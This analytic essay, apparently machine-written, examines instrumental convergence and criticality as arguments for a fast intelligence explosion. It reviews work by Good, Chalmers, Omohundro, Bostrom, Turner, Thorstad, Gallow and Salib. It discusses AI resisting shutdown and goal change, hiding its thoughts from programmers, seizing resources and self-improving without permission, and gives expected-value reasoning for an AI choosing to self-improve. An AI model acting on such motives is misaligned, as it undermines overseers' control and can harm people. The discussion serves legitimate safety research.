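# Instrumental convergence and criticality as arguments for fast gains in AI capability

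## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems help build better AI systems, those systems help build still better ones, and capability grows at an accelerating rate. Two ideas support the argument that such a period could be short. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and improving their cognition. Criticality, a term from nuclear physics, is the point at which a feedback process sustains itself without outside input. Convergence suggests that a capable AI would try to improve its own abilities, and criticality suggests that such improvements, whether made by AI or people, could lead to further ones without outside help. Together they suggest that an AI roughly as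 good at AI research as the people who built it could quickly lead to transformative capability, meaning AI ability great enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### What AI research consists of

Most AI systems today are neural networks, very large sets of numbers that a training procedure adjusts step by step until the system does well on the data or tasks its developers give it. Researchers try to improve that procedure and what goes into it, for example with a different arrangement of the network, a cleaner set of data or a new way of rewarding good answers. They write code for an idea, test it, usually on a small model because small models cost less to run, and compare the result with what they had before. Many ideas fail at this stage. The rest go through larger tests and eventually into a training run, the long computation, often on thousands of specialised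 chips, that produces the finished system.

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Adding more is one way to improve AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, says in *The Problem* that giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

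The other route is software progress, which means getting more capability from a fixed amount of compute. If a new training method reaches last year's test score with half the computation, software efficiency has doubled without any new hardware. Chips need factories, electricity and construction crews, whereas a company can copy a better algorithm onto every machine it owns. Arguments for a very short interval therefore tend to rely on software progress. But finding better algorithms requires experiments, which use compute.

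### Good's argument

People still quote the argument in the form that the British statistician I. J. Good gave it. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and they could match the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

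Good (1965) stated this argument briefly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

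The reasoning shows that the first machine could design a better one, but "unquestionably" is too strong for what Good claims would follow. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but capability levels off about 21 percent above where it began. The argument also sets no time limit, so a machine that needed thirty years to design its successor would still satisfy every step.

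Good considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and thought it "odds on" that it does not. An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay raised the possibility that certain scientific problems might be hard enough to hold up even an excellent machine intelligence for many years. In both works Good also considered a machine that does not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, by growing larger or acquiring new equipment. In the 1962 essay the machine works on its successor because people ask it to, and in both works Good treated the machine's own wishes only as a possible obstacle. The idea that almost any goal would give a machine reason to improve itself entered the literature much later, chiefly through Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012.

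### The five premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put Good's reasoning into numbered steps. He argued that there will be AI of human level, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds "absent defeaters", which he defined as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, active prevention, or disinclination. The last step relies on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

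Chalmers's argument starts before human-level AI exists. The version below covers the period after AI reaches roughly human ability at AI research, and it makes motives and limits explicit.

1. Most final goals give an agent reason to gain resources and better cognition.
2. A capable AI would act on that reason, or people would have it do the work.
3. AI research is work it can do.
4. Each improvement yields enough further improvement to pass a threshold, beyond which the process sustains itself or accelerates.
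5. No outside limit binds before transformative capability.

Conclusion: the interval between human-level ability at AI research and transformative capability may be short.

Premise 1 is instrumental convergence. Premise 2 gives two ways the research could get done, either of which is enough. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give reasons to take seriously the possibility that humans will direct AI to do it: states and companies have strong military and business incentives to build more capable AI, and no global body has the power to enforce a permanent halt, so any reluctance is likely to be local and temporary. If they are right, the conclusion could hold even if premise 1 is false, because an AI with no interest in improving itself would still do the research if its developers set it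 to the task.

Premise 3 covers the whole job. If a system writes excellent code but cannot tell which experiment is worth running, people still have to do part of the job.

Premise 4 is the claim of criticality. Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, k, the average number of new events that each event causes in the next round. The reaction sustains itself when k is at least 1. A process with k above 1 can still be slow if each round takes years. Turing compared minds with atomic piles in 1950.

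The proportionality thesis says that design capacity C grows in proportion to intelligence I, so that C = a × I for some positive constant a. Bales and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if amounts of intelligence behave something like ordinary numbers. Perhaps one can rank two systems by intelligence without there being any fact about how many times more intelligent one is than the other, in which case the thesis can't even be stated. They credit Chalmers with a solution, which is to drop the word "intelligence" and run the argument on any capability that amplifies itself, or that goes along with one that does. Researchers can at least measure the compute needed to reach a given test score and compare those amounts as ratios.

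Premise 5 does not require growth to continue forever. Chalmers grants that physics sets limits but says human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near them. Much nearer limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity or the time an experiment takes, matter more for the length of the interval. Any of these could be a bottleneck, an input that holds research back however plentiful the other inputs are.

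None of the five premises includes a duration, so the conclusion uses "may" and gives no figure. A figure would require premises about how much each round of improvement gains and how long a round lasts.

### Fast, discontinuous and soon

The five premises support the claim that progress will be fast, but not that it will be discontinuous or start soon. Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish these three claims.

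A discontinuity is a single jump far above the earlier trend. Growth can be fast without one. For example, a quantity that grows smoothly and doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. One lucky discovery could also raise AI ability overnight and leave it flat for the next twenty years, which would be a discontinuity without a period of fast growth.

Forecasts of how "soon" an ultraintelligent machine would arrive have a poor record. Good's date of 1978 passed without one, and so did 2000, the year by which, on Chalmers's reading, the 1965 paper predicted one. These misses count against Good's sense of how hard the first such machine would be to build, but they are very little evidence about what would happen after somebody built one. Someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time and still expect the later steps to follow quickly. Chalmers used separate terms for the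 two. He wrote that human-level AI would arrive "before long", meaning within centuries, and that each later step would come "soon after", meaning within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. Writing in 2010, he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) likewise claimed separately that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow it.

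### Calendar time and the amount of research left

How long it takes to reach a goal depends on how much research remains and how quickly researchers do it. In the simplest case, time equals work divided by speed. Work and speed can move in opposite directions, as an example that Chalmers quotes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows.

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers themselves experience time. If AIs that run at human speed take over the work, their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so the process would run through infinitely many doublings within four years. That is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. The arithmetic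 is still instructive because each doubling always takes two years of work, and the calendar time shrinks only because the workers speed up.

The collapse disappears if each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, because the easy ideas are found first. The workers double in speed but the task doubles in size, so every doubling still takes two calendar years, indefinitely. Evidence that AI makes researchers faster therefore settles only half of the question. A forecaster who says "two years from automated research to transformative AI" has also assumed something about how much research is left, which is much harder to observe.

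### How far the combined argument is a reconstruction

The authors discussed so far supply the parts of the five-premise argument, but they do not assemble it in that form. Good has the feedback loop without the convergent motive. Yudkowsky has both, in separate places. In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan challenged people who worry about one catastrophe to explain why the others do not keep them awake, and Yudkowsky (2016), in a post titled "So Far: Unfriendly AI Edition", replied with a list and asked which item Caplan denied:

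- Orthogonality: intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
- Instrumental convergence: a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, would want to improve itself, control resources and hide its real thoughts from its programmers.
- Rapid capability gain and large capability differences: AIs may gain in ability very quickly, or end up very far ahead, or some mixture of the two.
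- The three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem to solve.

Yudkowsky includes the wish to self-improve in his item on convergence and treats speed as a separate item. He does not derive one from the other. He concludes from the items combined that AI is dangerous, because it is not automatically nice, does harm by default and has a route to great power. Caplan (2016) also answered point by point, and agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. A reader who had a bet with Yudkowsky on the matter rejected convergence, arguing that real AIs would not pursue a goal in the relevant sense, and rejected rapid gain, arguing that that kind of progress soon runs out. These objections are unrelated, as one would expect if the two claims are independent.

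Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses Good's argument at length and treats it as a problem about returns. It begins from Good's paragraph under a heading about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning thinking ability used to gain more thinking ability. MIRI's 2025 statement also separates the feedback loop from the pursuit of power and resources. It bases the loop on how easily engineers, or the AI itself, can redesign digital systems, and brings in the pursuit of power and resources afterwards to explain why AI and humans would come into conflict.

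Of these works, the review by Bales and colleagues comes closest to joining the ideas. They too treat power-seeking and the "singularity hypothesis", their name for rapid recursive improvement, as separate arguments, each with its own objections. But they suggest that either could lead to the other. An AI with convergent reasons to improve itself "might trigger" the recursive process, or people might start the process and end up with a power-seeking AI.

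When the AI starts the process, instrumental convergence helps explain why it begins and continues. In Chalmers's terms, convergence removes one defeater, the machine's disinclination. An agent that gathers compute and uses it for research would also increase the effort going into improvement. How much improvement that effort produces is a separate question, which Bales and colleagues address through the proportionality thesis. They find the thesis less outlandish than it first appears, but conclude that neither its proponents nor its critics have made a fully convincing case.

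## Instrumental convergence and how strong the thesis is

Premise 1 is that most final goals give an agent reason to gain resources and better cognition. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would have several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk on the paper, he used the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. Unless its builders design it very carefully, he said, the robot will try to stop people from switching it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because all of these help it play more chess.

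In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis. He listed five goals he expected agents with very different final goals to share: survival, unchanged final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, whatever their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

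### Survival and stable goals

A chess robot can't win games after someone unplugs it. An agent can therefore have reason to keep operating even if it doesn't value its own existence, as long as its goal extends into the future and its later actions would help achieve it. An agent can also have reason to keep its current goal. If people changed the robot to value checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a worse outcome by its current goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody will make deals with it otherwise.

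*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes the claim that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their goals. The paper argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so afterwards the agent isn't failing to serve any of its goals. A defender of the thesis can reply that the agent makes the choice while it still has the old goal and can foresee that abandoning it would set that goal back.

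The argument for fast progress doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. An AI that protected its existence and its goals, but otherwise did nothing unusual, would not speed up AI research. The instrumental goals that could speed it up are acquiring resources and improving cognition.

### Resources

Most goals require matter, energy, space and time, and an agent with more of these can usually get a better result. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro pointed out that a chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It would also prefer to get resources early, because it could then use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them.

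Bostrom argued that an AI would have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had enough computers to run on, even if it lacked the social motives, such as status, that largely drive people to accumulate wealth. With mature technology, an agent can turn raw matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computation, backup copies and defences, and these could easily use up more than one planet.

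An agent may keep acquiring resources even if its goal looks easy to satisfy. Suppose it wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again in case it miscounted, and then run another test. Each test adds less expected value than the one before. But if the agent gives up nothing it cares about by testing more, and no other action has higher expected value, it will keep testing and keep acquiring whatever the tests require.

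A lot depends on that condition about cost. Bostrom's case for unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligence with no serious rivals and technology so advanced that a single self-copying probe could begin colonising space. He says that agents without cheap ways to acquire and use resources may often find the investment not worth making, and that competition between agents complicates the analysis in ways nobody fully understands. An AI that had only just reached human ability at AI research would probably be one of these agents, because the resource it would most want is compute, which is expensive and already belongs to somebody.

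### Better cognition

Omohundro's argument for self-improvement is that a system which finds a more efficient algorithm or a faster way to learn does the work once and performs better from then on. Suppose an improvement takes a week of work and makes the system 10 percent more productive. The system makes up the lost week after ten more weeks, and everything after that is gain. The improvement is worthwhile for a chess robot expected to play for years, but not for a system whose task ends in a few days. The argument therefore applies best to agents with long-term goals.

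Omohundro also expected such systems to remove their own irrationalities. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and use up its fuel. Competitors can exploit preferences like these, which pushes people and firms to become more rational, but only where a competitor has already spotted the weakness. He argued that an AI examining its own design would look for every weakness and remove any it could easily fix.

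Bostrom was more cautious. An agent with incoherent beliefs about probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never meets one, or never bets, it has little reason to correct them. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Learning and thinking also take time and storage. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An AI might also have a reason not to build an improved successor if the successor could have different goals.

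Many agents have a reason to improve their cognition, but the strength of that reason varies widely. Bostrom thought it would be very strong in one special case, where an agent has goals with almost no upper limit and could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. His separate category of better technology also includes software progress through algorithms that let an AI's mental functions run faster on the same hardware.

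### Three claims of different strength

Bostrom's thesis contains an inference. Certain intermediate goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves and adds a third claim, which he thinks arguments for AI catastrophe require. In plainer terms than his, the claims are:

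- **Usefulness:** some things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many goals and many situations.
- **Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would, on balance, pursue those things.
- **Extreme pursuit:** many intelligent agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The fact that something would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue it, because agents care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent that does pursue something useful may still not go to extremes to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also philosophers, compare AIs with nation-states. A state can seek power without destroying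 all its competitors, since it may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

The argument for fast progress needs the pursuit claim, at least where the AI rather than its developers starts the work. If we knew only that more compute is useful, every AI might recognize its value and never try to get any. The argument does not need extreme pursuit, because an AI that never harmed anyone and returned compute whenever its owners asked could still spend every permitted hour improving its algorithms. But the AI must pursue better cognition and more compute in particular, and put serious effort into doing so. Evidence that AIs avoid shutdown would support convergence in general but give little support to the claim about speed.

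### A model of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to state Omohundro's argument mathematically. They model a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total value.

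Suppose the agent does not care what happens in some region but can gain resources there without any lasting loss, as when solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. If those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every optimal plan includes taking them.

Another theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let *u* be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, *v* the best result it can get elsewhere with them, and *d* the largest difference that events in the region could make to the agent. If *v* > *u* + *d*, every optimal plan still takes resources from the region. For example, if the resources add 10 units to the best result elsewhere and events in the region can make a difference of at most 3, the agent still takes resources from the region.

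Their toy example is a universe of ones and zeros in which the agent wants ones. It can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. If it doesn't care about a region, and there are enough zeros elsewhere to turn into ones, it burns all or all but one of that region's digits. If it does care about the region, it still changes it, turning some zeros into ones and burning almost all the others.

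Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is still useful because it states an exact condition, that what the agent gains must exceed what it spends plus whatever weight it gives to leaving things as they are. The theorems do not show how often real agents would meet that condition. They also apply to an agent that always finds the best plan and stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, for instance as a resource that lets the agent act more often. The model supports the part of premise 1 about resources far better than the part about cognition.

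### Optimal policies and open options

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from an agent with a given goal, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study what agents would do across many possible goals. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An optimal policy earns the highest total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

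A small example shows how the argument works. An agent must choose between left and right. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently (outcome A). If it goes right, it enters a room from which it can reach whichever of three other outcomes it prefers (B, C or D). It cares only about where it ends up. Suppose chance sets the values of the four outcomes independently, using the same continuous distribution for each. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Left is the right choice only if A is best, which happens one time in four:

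P(right is optimal) = 3/4

With *n* outcomes on the right, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1). The result also holds without assuming that rewards are random. Any four different values, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. A gets the 10 in 6 of them, so going right is optimal in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues say "most" reward functions, they mean a count of this kind over rearrangements of the same rewards.

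They define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. If *R* is the reward function, *V*\*(*s*) the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state *s*, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where the average runs over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for merely being in the present state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the shutdown state has power 50, the average of one draw. The room on the right has power 75, the average of the highest of three draws.

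The general theorem compares two states by the sets of futures an agent can reach from them. If the first state's set contains a copy of the second's, with the states relabelled, the first state gives the agent at least as much power under most reward functions. Heading for the larger set also tends to be optimal, provided the two sets don't overlap with what the agent could reach by other actions. Shutdown usually leaves a single future open, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

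### What the theorems leave open about trained systems

The number 3/4 assumes that every arrangement of values is equally likely, but training makes some more likely than others. If developers trained an agent so well that it valued A most nine times out of ten, going right would be optimal only one time in ten, even though the room would still offer three outcomes.

The other main assumption, that the agent behaves optimally, matters less. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its settings, even if it doesn't choose optimally. The link to real systems is still conditional. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise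 the reward function they were trained on. Researchers have to study the systems to find out how far they optimise it.

Self-improvement fits the theorem only in part. The theorem would apply if better cognition only added new futures to those an agent could already reach. But improvement takes time and compute, and may change the agent. An agent that spends a year on its own design can no longer reach the futures in which it spent that year on something else. The larger set of futures it can reach by improving itself may therefore not contain a copy of the smaller set it could reach otherwise, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

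### Gallow's objection from random desires

If convergence holds for almost any goal, it should show up when an agent's desires are random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this using decision theory. He found that rational agents with random desires favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agents' desires, or keep options open. This list does not include gaining resources or self-improvement, the two goals that matter for the speed of capability gains.

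Random desires would not favour resources as such. If an agent had to choose between a world in which it has 1,000 chips and one in which it has 10, and the chips made no difference to anything it could do later, random desires would favour each world half the time. A defender of premise 1 can reply that compute is valuable almost entirely because of what it allows an agent to do next. Wherever more compute means more choices later, the bias towards open options that Gallow identifies gives some support for acquiring it.

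Bales and colleagues point out that his negative results also assume that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and nobody is planning to build such a system. They add that what matters is whether the intermediate goals serve the final goals that future AIs will actually have. An AI trained to design drugs or write software would have plenty of use for compute. But this reply gives up the idea that convergence follows from rationality alone and makes premise 1 depend on facts about training.

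Gallow would presumably welcome that. According to Thorstad, Gallow concludes that nobody can show agents will seek power in any problematic sense without more substantial assumptions about what they are like and what they want. Gallow also argues that an agent that wants to keep its options open might have reason not to disempower humans, since that would leave fewer agents to interact with. One could reply that, given Bostrom's picture of mature technology, a superintelligence could create other minds to interact with. Either way, this last dispute is about extreme pursuit, and an AI could speed up research without disempowering anyone.

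### Thorstad's four objections

Thorstad aims at extreme pursuit too, but some of his arguments would also weaken the pursuit claim if they succeed.

Thorstad begins with the informal argument that AIs will have goals their developers did not intend and will therefore seek catastrophic amounts of power. He accepts that training can go wrong. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys, and where there were many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. But he argues that a slight flaw, such as caring a little too much about whether people drink green tea, would not lead an agent to disempower humanity. An AI would do that only if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued some other goal so highly that it outweighed everything else. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would be so badly flawed, because language models already show considerable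 moral understanding. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused and gave moral reasons.

That exchange is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can recognise the right answer. A system may know what people value and still give it little weight when acting on a long task. Bales and colleagues also warn that a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous once in use. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no known example of a misgeneralised goal is nearly as severe as extreme pursuit requires. The objection matters little to the question of speed, since an AI with excellent values that wanted to cure cancer would have good reason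 to become a better scientist.

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues do not prove what the argument for catastrophe requires. They show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They define "power" broadly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might seek in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. Thorstad is right, and this weakens the argument for catastrophe. But he also says it would be unsurprising if artificial agents sought power in this broad sense. The argument for fast capability gains requires only this sense, provided that better cognition is one way for an agent to become more able to achieve its goals.

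Thorstad then uses the same counting method to challenge the argument. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within it, perhaps counting different numbers of sheep, but can never leave. If the left-hand choice in the earlier example led to 100 such states instead of one, the best outcome would lie in Dreamland 100 times out of 103. The theorem would then imply that most agents would go there. If that is correct, developers have an easy way to keep AIs out of trouble. If it is absurd, because any sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

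I think most defenders should accept the second conclusion and stop relying on counts.

 The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares needs no counting of this kind. It asks whether resources would help an agent achieve the goal it has, and a hundred ways of counting sheep are no help to an AI that wants to design drugs. (Thorstad says that a longer version of his paper argues against their model as well.)

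The remaining objection is that agents act on the values they have, so the number of rearrangements of those values that would change their behavior is not evidence about what they will do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that would make him a criminal, without making him any more likely to be one. Similarly, an AI that learns values reasonably well from reasonably good training does not need luck to end up with harmless ones.

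This is a good objection to using the theorems as forecasts. The best reply is that training has its own bias, which may favour premise 1. Developers want AI systems that can finish long and difficult jobs, and more compute and better methods help with most such jobs. But developers also train systems to stay within the budgets and permissions people set for them. An agent that cares about those limits may see how useful more compute would be and still not try to get it.

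## Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

Premise 2 is that a capable AI would act on its reasons to gain resources and better cognition, or that people would have it do the research. The AI's own motives matter mainly when nobody has told it to do the work. In that case, the convergent goals of improving its cognition and preserving its final goal can conflict. Better cognition would help the AI achieve its final goal, but may require training a new system, which may not share that goal.

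*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists becoming more capable and keeping its goals unchanged as two things an agent has an incentive to do, and uses a brain implant to show how they can conflict. Most people would turn down an implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. An agent faces this problem whether it modifies itself or builds a separate successor. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same.

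Many people who worry about AI expect that an AI able to improve its own cognition would choose to do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." It gives the usual reason, that being smarter helps with almost any goal.

### Salib's argument

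Peter Salib (2024), a law professor, took the opposite view in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He starts from the standard argument that people should fear AI more capable than themselves, which adds the alignment problem to orthogonality and instrumental convergence: nobody knows how to make sure that a system has the goal its maker intended. None of this depends on the maker being human. An AI deciding whether to build a better AI therefore has the same reasons to hesitate. (Salib says that words like "fear" can be read as metaphors here. He only needs AIs that act as if they had such attitudes.)

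The economist Joshua Gans had used formal economic models to make a similar case in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Salib admires the paper but thinks it assumes too much, in particular that an AI could improve itself only by creating specialised AIs to accumulate power, and that the AI could not solve the alignment problem.

Salib explains why an AI that copies its own goal into its successor could end up competing with it. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips was trained using an objective function, a formula that scored its behaviour. Suppose the formula gave the AI credit only for paperclips it made itself. If the AI copies the formula into a successor, the successor gets credit only for its own paperclips. The two then compete for metal, and the successor is better at competing.

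The AI could instead arrange for a single formula to score both itself and its successor, so that they succeed or fail together. But the successor might still learn a different goal from the same scores. An AI that scored well by bending metal into paperclips might come to value bending for its own sake. Its successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI, which cares about bending, would regard it as a failure. To pass on what it really values, the original would have to find that goal among the billions of numbers in its network. People don't know how to do this either, which is one of the main obstacles to aligning AI with human goals.

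On Salib's account, an AI will hold back from improving itself if it can see the risk but cannot yet align a successor. Whether AIs are ever in that position depends on the order in which they become able to see the risk, improve AI and solve alignment. If they solve alignment before they see the risk, they never have a reason to pause. If they can improve AI before they see the risk, they do so until they see it.

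Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve AI, and then to solve alignment, because they will probably master easier problems before harder ones. To recognize the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve AI deliberately, it must also be able to do research beyond the state of the art. Alignment should be harder still, because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable AI with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Human abilities follow the same order. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a small number can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

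He concludes that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People might still push ahead without the AIs' agreement, or build narrow systems that improve AI but aren't aware of having goals. He regards both as serious dangers.

### How likely a shared goal has to be

Salib's argument shows that improvement carries a risk, but an agent may have good reason to take a risk. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of goal achievement if it stays as it is, 100 from an improved successor that shares its goal, and nothing from one that does not. Let *p* be the chance that the successor shares its goal. Improvement is worthwhile if

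100*p* > 10, or *p* > 10%

The agent should therefore go ahead even if the successor will probably have a different goal, as long as the chance of a shared goal is better than one in ten. Salib's conclusion follows only if alignment is so difficult that the chance is lower than that.

The threshold depends on how much the agent has to gain. An agent that can nearly achieve its goal unaided might expect 10 units alone and 12 from a successor with the right goal, so it would need to be more than 83% sure that the successor would have that goal. If such a successor could achieve 10,000 units, any chance above one in a thousand would be enough. Salib's argument is therefore more convincing for agents with modest goals than for the agent Bostrom had in mind, whose goals have almost no upper limit.

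A successor with a different goal could also do harm, for example by taking the original agent's resources. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of zero, improvement is worthwhile only if 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > 10, which raises the threshold for *p* to 40%.

An intelligence explosion involves many rounds of improvement, and the risk of losing the original goal accumulates. Suppose each round doubles what the agent can achieve and has a 90% chance of preserving its goal. The chance that the goal survives ten rounds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But a successor that still has the goal can achieve 1,024 times as much, so the expected result is about 357 times what it was at the start. An agent that maximised expected value would go through all ten rounds, knowing that its final successor would probably have a different goal. It would stop earlier if it disliked risk, or if its goal could not be achieved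 a thousand times over.

This calculation assumes that the agent knows the odds and acts on them correctly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) examines agents that do not. A perfect optimiser that judged changes by its current goals would have no reason to accept one that made it worse at serving them. The paper concludes that self-modification can make an imperfect optimiser's alignment deteriorate exponentially, but that incomplete knowledge alone does not. An AI of roughly human ability would optimise imperfectly, which is a good reason for it to be cautious. However, it could also change its goals by mistake, through a series of modifications it had wrongly judged safe.

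### Whether an AI could pass on its goals

An AI that solved the alignment problem could improve itself without this risk. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim urged AIs not to help make AI more capable, for reasons much like Salib's. A commenter on the post replied that the argument works only if alignment is nearly impossible. If the problem is only slightly too hard for people, a machine slightly smarter than people might solve it.

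Another participant guessed that an AI as good at research as the best humans would have little difficulty finding ways to improve while changing its values only by an acceptable amount. It could run its own program and the process that created it, and could to some extent understand and change that process. It might improve just by choosing better training material for itself. Since the process that created it had already produced one AI with its character, it might well produce similar ones.

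Salib's example of bending and casting shows that using the same process does not guarantee the same goal. But the agent in the earlier calculation needs only a better than one-in-ten chance that its successor will share its goal, and it could raise that chance by testing the successor thoroughly before giving it any power.

Salib says that if alignment turns out to be easier than improving AI, people will probably solve it soon too, and the world will be safer than he otherwise expects. But this doesn't support his prediction of a plateau, because AIs that could easily pass on their goals would have no reason to pause.

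### Improvements that leave the goal alone

Many improvements don't involve training a successor. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one reader of a shorter version of Salib's paper listed some examples: learning more about the world, running more copies, building better processors and training narrow AIs to use as tools. The reader expected an AI to find enough of these to take it well above human level.

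Salib agreed that such improvements carry less risk of changed goals, but he thought they were also less likely to transform what an AI can do. He also had worries about some of them. If an AI's goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", every copy is a new competitor. Large groups also tend to act in ways their members did not intend, as companies and governments do. Building faster hardware might require a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. A very large increase in speed could also change an AI's priorities, because a mind that runs much faster than everything around it faces different problems.

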